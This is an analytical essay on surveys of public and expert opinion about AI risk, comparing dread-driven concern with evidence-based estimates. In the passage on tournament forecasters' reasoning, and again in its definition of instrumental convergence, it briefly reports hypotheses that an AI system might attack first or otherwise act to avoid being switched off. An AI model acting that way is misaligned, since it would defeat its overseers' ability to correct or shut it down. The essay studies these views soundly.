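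### What a "concerned" answer can measure

Roser concludes from the Quinnipiac poll that most Americans believe AI poses a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, since a person who thought the chance was zero would have little reason to be concerned. But the answers don't show how large people think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 3 could both truthfully say they are very concerned, because even 1 in 1,000 is a lot when everyone could die. Ruth, Daniel and Maria, who reported the same worry for three different reasons, could also have given the same answer.

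Low concern is just as hard to interpret. Someone who is "not so concerned" may think that AI could never kill everyone, or that it could but not for a century, or that there is no point in worrying about something they can't prevent.

The question also doesn't measure how much the risk matters to people compared with other problems, or what they would give up to reduce it. Quinnipiac came closer when it found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, though few respondents probably expected a slowdown to hurt them personally. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that job loss was the leading fear in a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI, the ones about extinction did worst, though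 people can be concerned about extinction without putting it first.

Quinnipiac published its poll three weeks after what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described as an online panic over researchers' estimates of the risk. Some respondents may have been reacting to news they had just read, which could have informed them, frightened them or both.

The percentages therefore show that concern is widespread, but not whether it is warranted. The way people's answers fit together offers more clues.

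### Whether different worries rise and fall together

If a general feeling about AI determines how worried people are, those who worry most about one harm should also worry most about the others. If people judge each harm on its own evidence, the pattern should be more mixed, with some fearing scams but not job losses and others the reverse.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 through an online recruitment platform. Participants rated 16 concerns about AI, shown in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. One dominant factor accounted for about 50 percent of the variance, close to the 53 percent that Livingston found for government uses of AI.

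The factor and the correlations are nearly the same piece of evidence, though Travis M. presents them as two. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.48, the best single summary score would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or about 51 percent, of the variance.

A general feeling could produce this pattern, because a person who is uneasy about AI may rely on that unease when answering all 16 questions. A general belief could also produce it, because someone who thinks that AI is improving quickly and that its makers are careless has a reason to worry about jobs, weapons and fraud all at once. Such a belief would not be unusual, since 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

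*Conditional Values* (2026), which compares attitudes across countries, offers some support for the second explanation. The best predictor of people's attitudes to AI was whether they thought science and technology were beneficial in general. But leaving that question out lowered the model's accuracy by only about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so answers to other questions contained much of the same information. A favourable view of science may itself be partly a feeling.

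The concerns could also rise and fall together because some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, and all 16 questions used the same scale. For this habit alone to produce an average correlation of 0.48, it would have to account for nearly half the variance in a typical answer. That seems like a lot, so the habit probably explains only part of the correlation.

The GAAIS, a questionnaire with both favourable and unfavourable statements about AI, provides a partial check on whether habits of answering shape the results. If people tended to agree with everything, their scores on the two sets of statements would rise together. In *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, a study of the Hungarian version, the scores moved in opposite directions, as in the original research. A habit of agreeing can't explain that, but a habit of choosing extreme answers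 might, because a person with a slightly negative view would then strongly agree with the unfavourable statements and strongly disagree with the favourable ones.

People's ranking of the concerns is harder to explain by dread. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three, followed by job losses. Autonomous weapons were sixth and handing control to AI was seventh. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every field, was thirteenth, below concern about students and artists who pretend not to have used AI. Many neighbouring items were too close to rank reliably, but the top three were clearly above superintelligence.

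If dread set the level of concern, superintelligence should have ranked near the top, because it is the item most closely associated with catastrophe and loss of control. People may have thought it unlikely, or discounted it because it has no precedent. Scams are much less catastrophic but already common, so people judging by probability could reasonably rank them first.

In an experiment within the survey, about half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence included the phrase "the end of all life on earth". The longer texts raised average concern by only 0.14 points out of 4, which was not statistically significant. This is surprising if vividness strongly affects concern about AI, but many participants already knew about these dangers, and some of the longer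 texts were partly reassuring. The one on bias, for example, noted that human decisions can be biased too.

Participants worried more about society than about themselves. When asked about AI's effects on society, 55 percent chose one of the two highest levels of concern, compared with 35 percent when asked about their own lives. Individually, 43 percent gave a higher level of concern for society than for their own lives, and only 2.4 percent did the reverse. Someone who expects AI to take one job in ten can reasonably worry about the country while expecting to keep their own job. But if nearly everyone expects other people to lose their jobs, some of them are worrying too little about their own.

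### Judged risk and judged benefit

The affect heuristic predicts that people who see more risk in AI will see less benefit in it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 1,100 people in Germany and 71 statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. The statements ranged from AI being humorous to AI deciding about people's deaths. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely they were to come true, how much risk they posed to them personally, how useful they would be, and how positive or negative they felt about them.

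On a scale from −100 to 100 percent, the average rating was 35 percent for risk, −5 percent for benefit and −20 percent for overall value. People saw the greatest risks in criminals misusing AI, AI supervising private life and AI determining warfare. They saw the greatest benefits in medical diagnosis, innovation and better health.

Statements with higher average risk ratings had lower average benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.524. This is weak evidence for the affect heuristic. Many of the statements described plainly good or bad outcomes, so even people who judged every statement correctly would have produced a negative correlation. For example, criminal misuse of AI is risky and useless to most people, while better health is useful by definition.

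The correlation between people was stronger, at −0.639, with those who saw more risk on average also seeing less benefit. The statements can't fully explain this, since everyone drew from the same list, although a person who happened to draw grimmer ones would have rated risk higher and benefit lower. The result fits the affect heuristic, but disagreement about how well developers will control AI could also produce it.

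Some respondents seem to have reasoned differently. People who thought the developments more likely gave slightly higher ratings for both risk (0.212) and benefit (0.143), as one would expect if they thought AI would be more powerful. A correlation of −0.639 also means that perceived benefit accounts for about 41 percent of the variance in perceived risk, so some people could still see a great deal of both. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, also notes that a person can find AI useful and still be afraid of it.

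Brauner and colleagues then calculated the contributions of risk and benefit to the overall rating of a statement. Benefit had the larger weight, 0.672 compared with −0.490 for risk. (Their abstract gives 0.710 and −0.504.) Together the two explained about 96 percent of the variance.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because it describes averages over many respondents, so Sjöberg's objection to averaging applies. "Useful" and "positive" also mean nearly the same thing, and the two ratings correlated at 0.904. The researchers also asked about harm to society, but dropped that question because its answers correlated at 0.928 with the ratings of personal risk. Respondents may have answered several questions from one overall impression, or they may have seen little difference between the questions.

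Across the 71 statements, likelihood ratings did not correlate significantly with risk ratings (0.150). This doesn't establish probability neglect, because many of the likely developments were good ones, and people would not be expected to rate better health as riskier because it was more likely. Respondents may also have rated how risky each development would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it was.

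It is also uncertain whether feelings come before beliefs. Hanel, Coelho and Monteiro tested a model in which fear and other feelings shape what people expect from AI, and those expectations shape their attitudes. The model fitted the data well, but the reverse order might fit about as well, as with Sjöberg's model of attitudes to nuclear waste.

### Distinct groups or one scale

An average level of concern could hide different groups, such as people who fear every use of AI and people who fear only for their jobs. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) looked for such groups in the answers 5,255 American adults gave to a Pew survey in August 2024. In six questions, respondents said how concerned they were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. In three others, they said whether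 they were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation went far enough.

The researchers used latent class analysis, which assumes that each person belongs to one of a few hidden groups and that differences between the groups explain any correlation between answers to different questions. Within a group, knowing a person's answer to one question should not help predict their answer to another.

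For example, suppose 60 percent of people belong to a calm group, whose members have a 20 percent chance of saying "very concerned" to any question, and the rest belong to a worried group, whose members have a 90 percent chance. On each question, 48 percent of people will say they are very concerned. If the answers to two questions were unrelated, 0.48 × 0.48, or 23 percent, would say so both times. With the two groups, the share is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.9², or about 35 percent. The analysis starts from the answers and finds the groups that best account for such differences.

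Rafe and colleagues settled on four groups. The last two columns of the table show each group's average answers to questions not used to form the groups.

| Group | Share of adults | Usual answer about AI risks | Aggressive driving (1 = most serious, 3 = least) | AI and human drivers (1 = AI much better, 4 = humans much better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Varied, often low | 1.55 | 2.32 |
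| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 1.35 | 2.42 |

Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups are different kinds of people and not just points on a single scale. But three of the groups mostly chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" for all six risks. If concern varied smoothly from low to high, dividing people into four groups by their level of concern would produce much the same result.

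The statistics do not establish that four is the right number of groups. The usual measure for choosing the number kept improving up to seven groups, the most the researchers tried. They chose four because the improvements were getting smaller and a fifth group would have contained only 1.5 percent of the sample. The method's main assumption is that answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, but they were still related in 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The researchers attribute this partly to the five-point scale that the six risk questions shared, so people's habits in using such scales may have affected these results too.

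The comparison of AI with human drivers is the best evidence for distinct groups. If people differed only in how alarmed they were, the most alarmed should have had the lowest opinion of AI drivers, but the Moderate Skeptics did. Rafe and colleagues suggest that opinions of AI drivers depend more on trust in AI than on concern about it. Their figures make that doubtful, because 79 percent of the Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 46 percent of the Moderate Skeptics.

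The most alarmed group also rated all six driving hazards in the survey, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious than any other group did. This resembles what Sjöberg calls general risk sensitivity. It suggests that part of the group's concern about AI has little to do with AI, since knowing more about chatbots is not a reason to worry more about drunk driving. However, the differences were small, at most about a quarter of a point on a three-point scale. The alarmed group also reported experiencing road rage more often, so some of them may live among worse drivers.

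Age, sex, income, politics and other personal characteristics explained little about who belonged to which group. But Black respondents had 40 percent higher odds than white respondents of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. Rafe and colleagues connect this to the use of algorithms in policing and credit scoring, which has harmed some communities more than others. If they are right, these respondents may be more alarmed because they face more risk.

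### Personality and gloom about AI

If anxious people worry more about AI than calm people who have seen the same evidence, something besides the evidence must be affecting at least one group. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano studied this with 402 American adults recruited online in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT launched. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that half of the participants talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering questions about AI, their personality and their social life.

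Most participants in Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". This contrasts with Quinnipiac's 73 percent, but Quinnipiac asked a different question of a different kind of sample three years later. Participants who were lonelier or more neurotic (easily made anxious or upset) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Those who were more agreeable, sociable and familiar with technology had more favourable views.

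The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size. *GAAIS-J*, a study of the Japanese version of the GAAIS, suggests that neuroticism may not matter much. Neuroticism correlated at 0.141 with negative attitudes to AI and at −0.172 with positive ones, so it accounted for only about 2 or 3 percent of the variance. Other traits had somewhat stronger links; for example, conscientious people had fewer negative attitudes (−0.231).

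Even a strong correlation between anxiety and estimates of AI risk would not show whether anxious or calm people were biased, because the correlation doesn't depend on which estimate the evidence supports. Suppose anxious people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent on average and calm people put it at 5 percent. The anxious group's estimate is too high if the best evidence supports 5 percent, and the calm group's is too low if it supports 10 percent. Both estimates are too high if the evidence supports 1 percent, and both are too low if it supports 30 percent.

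The difference may reflect real differences in risk rather than bias. An insecure job may make a person anxious and also give them more to lose if AI replaces workers. A lonely person may have more reason to fear becoming dependent on a chatbot. The Chapman survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but Marketplace's reporter could not tell from the data whether using it had reassured them or optimists were more likely to use it.

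People's wider beliefs about the future may also affect how they see AI. In a survey of 1,409 Americans described by the University of California, Irvine's School of Social Ecology, about one-third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Respondents' beliefs about the end of the world were related to their views on climate change, nuclear conflict and emerging technologies. Someone who already expected the world to end soon when they first heard about AI might accept it as the likely cause on very little evidence, while someone sure that the world cannot end could dismiss good evidence just as easily.

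### Which findings fit heuristic dread

The link between concern about AI and concern about driving fits heuristic dread better than careful assessment of AI. So does the German respondents' tendency to give matching answers about risk, harm and value. Neither finding is strong, because the differences over driving were small and the German questions overlapped in meaning.

Several results count against dread as the main explanation of public concern about AI. People ranked scams and misinformation well above superintelligence as concerns, and longer, more vivid descriptions hardly raised their concern. More people worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents, although a machine acting on its own seems harder to control. A defender of the dread account could reply that people play down superintelligence because it is unprecedented or too large to imagine. But if dread explains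 high concern and these other mechanisms explain low concern, the account fits any ranking, so the ranking is not evidence for it.

Most of the findings, including the negative correlation between risk and benefit, fit both heuristic dread and warranted concern. The three-quarters of Americans who are concerned about extinction may be concerned because the idea is frightening or because they have heard that AI researchers take it seriously. The single dominant factor could come from unease about AI or from a reasoned distrust of the companies that build it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people new evidence about the danger and see whether their concern changed.

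## Whether expert estimates show the same patterns

Those who say the public overreacts to a hazard usually mean that people worry about it more than experts do. That comparison is useful only if experts judge from evidence, without the shortcuts that affect everyone else. In the 1970s there seemed to be good evidence that they did. In *Rating the Risks*, the ratings of professional risk assessors closely followed technical estimates of yearly deaths and were unrelated to how much the assessors thought people dreaded a hazard.

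### How strong the evidence about experts is

Many later writers concluded that experts judge risks more accurately than the public. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts' judgments are more accurate, or even different.

Experts did give lower ratings than the public in most of these studies, but lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. The belief that experts are more accurate was based on the study of the 30 hazards, which had only 15 experts. Their ratings correlated with yearly deaths at 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the three lay groups. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) point out in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that the researchers asked everyone to rate "risk" without making clear to the lay participants that death rates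 were the standard. Lay participants who also counted catastrophic potential would have lowered the correlation without being wrong about deaths. Wright and colleagues also doubt that anyone could be an expert on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans at once.

In the more recent studies, the experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic traits linked to how people judge risk, so expertise may not have caused the gap in their judgments.

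In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe gave experts a task closer to their own work. They asked life underwriters, who assess how risky it is to insure a person's life, and university students to estimate how likely people were to die from various causes. Both groups' direct estimates were too high, and the students' were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at judging how many times deadlier one cause was than another, although both groups underestimated these differences.

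Wright and colleagues think the underwriters had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and American forecasters have been very accurate. An underwriter may approve a 25-year policy for someone who dies in the twentieth year, too late for anyone to learn from the decision. Senior underwriters train junior ones by checking whether the juniors' judgments match their own, which can pass on the seniors' errors as well as their skills.

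AI researchers get quick feedback on much of their work, such as whether a program runs or a model passes a test, but none on whether AI will cause a global catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. Slovic warned in *Perception of Risk* that experts are prone to many of the same biases as lay people when they have to go beyond their data and rely on intuition. Anyone who estimates the chance of human extinction by 2100 has to rely on intuition in this way.

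Experts still know more than other people about how developers train AI systems and how those systems behave in tests. That knowledge should help them answer some questions, such as whether a safety method works. It helps less with predicting how governments would respond to an accident, or whether a disaster that killed millions would go on to kill everyone.

### What researchers and the public worry about

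*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies to a survey of AI researchers. The team ran the survey from University College London in June and July 2024, inviting 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The paper compares their answers with those of the British public in a 2023 official survey.

Only 9 percent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. But when both groups chose from a list of ways AI could harm people, they had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about AI's benefits. In the public survey, 36 percent said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the researchers.

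American surveys have found a similar gap. In 2024 surveys for the Pew Research Center, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 76 percent of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of US adults. Both groups could be right, because someone with skills that AI companies want has more to gain than someone whose job AI might replace.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe, accounted for 3.4 percent.

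That last figure is somewhat too low because the researchers separately counted "alignment and control" (whether AI will act in line with human values), at 4.0 percent, and the loss of human agency, at 1.0 percent. All three add up to at most 8.4 percent, since one answer could belong to several categories, and that is still less than malicious use alone.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives in the media and in policy. The figure is good evidence that most researchers are more concerned about other things, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 5 percent might still answer "misinformation" because she sees it every day or can do something about it. Another might put the chance at one in a million and still name extinction because nothing else would be as bad.

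In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, experts chose the three risks that concerned them most and also rated how severe the harm from each risk would be. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 for concern but twentieth for severity.

### Whether experts separate risk from benefit

If the affect heuristic shapes expert opinion, the experts who see the most benefit in AI should see the least risk. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by their views. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9 percent of the scientists belonged to a group that saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public. Another 20.6 percent of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4 percent of the public.

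One overall feeling about AI can't easily explain why so many scientists saw both benefits and risks. But about a fifth of the scientists had a simply favourable view of it. Some may have examined the risks and found them small, while others may have overlooked them because they liked the technology.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate the 71 statements from their earlier German survey. They used the same method and scales, from −100 to 100 percent.

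| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Personal risk | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Benefit | 15.3% | −5.2% |
| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

Experts who saw more risk on average also tended to see less benefit, but the correlation was only −0.295, compared with −0.639 for the public. Perceived benefit accounted for only about 9 percent of the variance in the experts' perceived risk. The affect heuristic may be weaker in experts, who can consider an application's uses and dangers separately. The correlation may also be weaker because people who see no use in AI rarely become AI researchers. Their absence narrows the range of opinion among experts, which can weaken a correlation by itself.

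The experts also gave risk less weight than the public did when judging whether a development would be good or bad. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may have made risk matter less to the experts. If so, familiarity may have left some of them too calm, as it can with ordinary users.

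Experts and the public disagreed most about the likelihood of the statements closest to dread. Experts rated the likelihood of "AI destroys humanity" at −76.0 percent, while the public rated it at −19.8 percent. For "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", experts gave −24.2 percent and the public gave 18.1 percent. The predictions covered only the next ten years, so an expert could call both outcomes unlikely and still worry about them happening later this century.

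On several other statements, the experts saw more risk than the public did. They rated the risk of AI knowing everything about them at 74.4 percent, compared with 60.8 percent for the public, and the risk of AI dividing society at 58.3 percent, compared with 46.7 percent.

Chance could explain much of the wider spread in the experts' ratings across the statements, which Brauner and colleagues treat as a sign of more nuanced thinking. Each statement had about 25 expert ratings and about 230 from the public, and an average of 25 answers varies by chance about three times as much as an average of 230. Some of the public's ratings also suggest haste. The public rated the usefulness of "AI destroys humanity" at only −29.4 percent, on a scale that went down to −100.

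The experts were also younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51, and 93 of the 119 were men, while slightly more than half of the public sample were women. Rowe and Wright found this weakness in earlier research, and it means that training in AI may not be why the experts were less worried.

### Estimates of a global catastrophe

Before ChatGPT, the largest attempt to get careful numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 89 experts, some of them in AI. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and could change their answers.

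The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for the long-term questions they rewarded participants who accurately predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. This gives participants a reason to take each other's arguments seriously, but they can also do well when they all share a mistake.

The institute now runs a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In a separate survey in February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the existential risk field gave estimates.

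The table compares median estimates for this century. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, defines extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. In both the XPT and LEAP, a catastrophe means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (XPT) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
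| AI experts (XPT) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Superforecasters (XPT) | 2022 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% |
| AI experts (XPT) | 2022 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% |
| Experts (LEAP), if AI progress is slow | 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% |
| Experts (LEAP), if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 10% |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |

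The last row is not directly comparable with the others. The question did not mention AI, so it covered every cause, and it included permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

AI improved greatly between 2022 and 2026. Yet the LEAP experts' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, even assuming rapid progress, was slightly below the XPT experts' median. This counts against the idea that expert estimates simply rise with each advance, but it doesn't show that experts became calmer, because the two panels had different members.

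In LEAP, slow progress means that by 2030 AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress. For a catastrophe by 2050, the median estimates were 1 and 5 percent. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters attributed the difference partly to faster progress leaving governments and society less time to adapt.

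The experts also expected rapid progress to bring larger benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they predicted that it would add almost 16 years to American life expectancy in 2100, and slow progress six years. Their estimates of both risk and benefit were higher for rapid progress, whereas under the affect heuristic a higher estimate of risk should go with a lower estimate of benefit.

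The public sometimes gave lower estimates than the experts. LEAP asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

If dread had inflated the public's estimates of every AI disaster, the public's figure should have been the highest. The figure may have been low because such an event could happen in many ways and people tend to forget some of them, like the students who underestimated the missing branches in the diagram of the car. The forecasters most often mentioned errors in infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, so someone who thinks only of killer robots could easily give too low an estimate.

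In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction much lower than the experts did, but in LEAP they thought a smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did. Their low estimates of extinction therefore seem to reflect doubt that an accident would grow until it killed nearly everyone, rather than a general belief that AI is safe.

The reasons participants wrote down during the tournament support this reading. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by finding them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Participants with high estimates replied that companies and governments would hand over such systems because AI would run them more efficiently. They added that an AI system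 might attack first to avoid being switched off, and that it would need to succeed only once.

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave the largest share to AI. This is consistent with low estimates of the risk, because a person can think a disaster is unlikely and still believe the world spends too little on preventing it.

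### What eighteen risks of 10 percent add up to

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* produced much more alarming numbers. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

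Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10 percent of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest averages were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical and cost-effective measures, five risks remained above 10 percent and all 24 remained above 5 percent.

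If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 percent chance of happening within five years, and the risks were independent, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 percent. That leaves about an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in that time.

The experts never gave that figure, and the researchers warn against inferring it, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The 24 risks also overlap. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed two million people, the event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a company had released the AI system early to beat a rival, the event could also count under competitive dynamics.

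If each of the 18 risks had a 10 percent chance, but overlap meant they were really three independent disasters listed six times each, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If they were all the same disaster, it would be 10 percent. With the study's actual averages, it can't be lower than 21.5 percent, the figure for the most likely risk, because the chance of at least one happening is never lower than the chance of any single one.

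The word "catastrophic" also covered a very wide range. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person on Earth. The researchers first set the cost threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they learned that some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

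This helps explain why the estimates for environmental harm and for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10 percent even with new measures. Either could cost $100 billion without a single dramatic event. An expert who gave unemployment a 12 percent chance of being catastrophic was not necessarily predicting deaths on the scale described in the LEAP question. The definition alone could explain much of the gap between the Delphi study's 21.5 percent over five years and LEAP's 1 percent by 2030 with rapid progress.

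LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a better comparison because it used the same financial limit and a much lower number of deaths. LEAP's experts and superforecasters put the chance of such an event by 2031 at no more than one in four. That is close to the lowest total the Delphi averages allow and far below 85 percent, although LEAP did not count intangible harms.

Three features of the study may have raised its numbers. It reports means, which a few large estimates can raise a great deal. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 91 percent, the mean is 10 percent and the median is 1 percent. Experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people often specialise in a risk because it worries them. Finally, the form listed "catastrophic" as one of five boxes to fill, and that wording can itself lead people to assign points to it.

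Wright and colleagues advise making sure that probabilities are consistent with each other when nobody can check their accuracy. An expert who gave each of 18 independent risks a 10 percent probability would also have to accept an 85 percent probability that at least one of them occurs. Anyone who finds that absurd has to lower some of the estimates or explain how the risks overlap. The Delphi researchers did not ask for a combined probability, so the experts did not have to reconcile one with their separate estimates.

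### Why experts disagree with each other

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* finds that roughly half of the variation in its expert forecasts comes from differences between experts and half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. A single median therefore leaves out substantial disagreement and uncertainty.

Part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Sjöberg measured a similar general sensitivity to risk in the public, and the Americans most alarmed about AI also tend to be the most alarmed about bad driving. Some participants may be more anxious than others, or more comfortable with very small probabilities. But someone with good reason to think that governments handle emergencies badly should also raise all three estimates.

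The gap between experts and superforecasters was wider for some hazards than for others, which general sensitivity can't explain. The two groups nearly agreed about a natural disease that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians of 0.85 percent for specialists in biological risk and 1 percent for superforecasters. For an engineered disease, the medians were 3 percent for experts and 0.8 percent for superforecasters, and for AI they were 12 and 2.13 percent. There have been many plagues, but no global catastrophe from an engineered disease or from AI. People seem to disagree most where they have the least historical evidence, which is also where Slovic expected experts to rely on intuition.

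Selection can skew expert estimates, because the experts who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and 900 put it at 2 percent. If half of the more worried group and 1 percent of the others attend a conference on catastrophic risks, 50 of the 59 attendees will be from the more worried group. The median estimate at the conference will be 25 percent, although the median in the field is 2 percent.

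Something like this very probably affected the February 2026 survey, because people who think extinction unlikely rarely make a career of preventing it. It could also have affected the Delphi study, which let experts nominate themselves. Its researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

Self-selection can also skew surveys that invite a whole field. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed replies from about 4 percent of the people they invited, so even a modest difference in who chose to answer could change the results. Pew Research Center (2025) cautions that its findings represent only the experts who responded.

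Selection explains why groups differ, but not which group is right. People may join a safety organisation because they have studied the arguments more closely than their colleagues. Superforecasters are also a selected group, who earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a few years. Expecting little change often works well on such questions, but it may work less well for a technology that has no precedent.

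Researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to tell O'Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Hardly any company researchers named the environment as their greatest worry, compared with 2 percent of university researchers. Both results fit the experiment in which students interpreted the same evidence differently depending on which side of a lawsuit they played. But researchers who think AI is safe may also be more willing to work for a company that builds it.

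Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name job losses (9 percent against 7) or hype (7 percent against 4) as their greatest worry, so they did not play down every problem. A financial interest can also favour warnings. An executive who warns that AI will soon surpass humans may be sincere and well informed, but is also telling investors that the product is powerful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about superintelligence.

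Experts might disagree about AI risk because some have never encountered the main arguments for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

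This fits the view that some experts are calm because they know little about the danger, but it also fits the view that people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it. If lack of exposure were the main cause, people's views should converge once they have heard each other's arguments, and mostly they have not. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers offered rewards for persuading others.

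The organisers then tried a smaller, more intensive discussion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far towards the other. By then everyone knew the arguments, so they must have weighed them differently.

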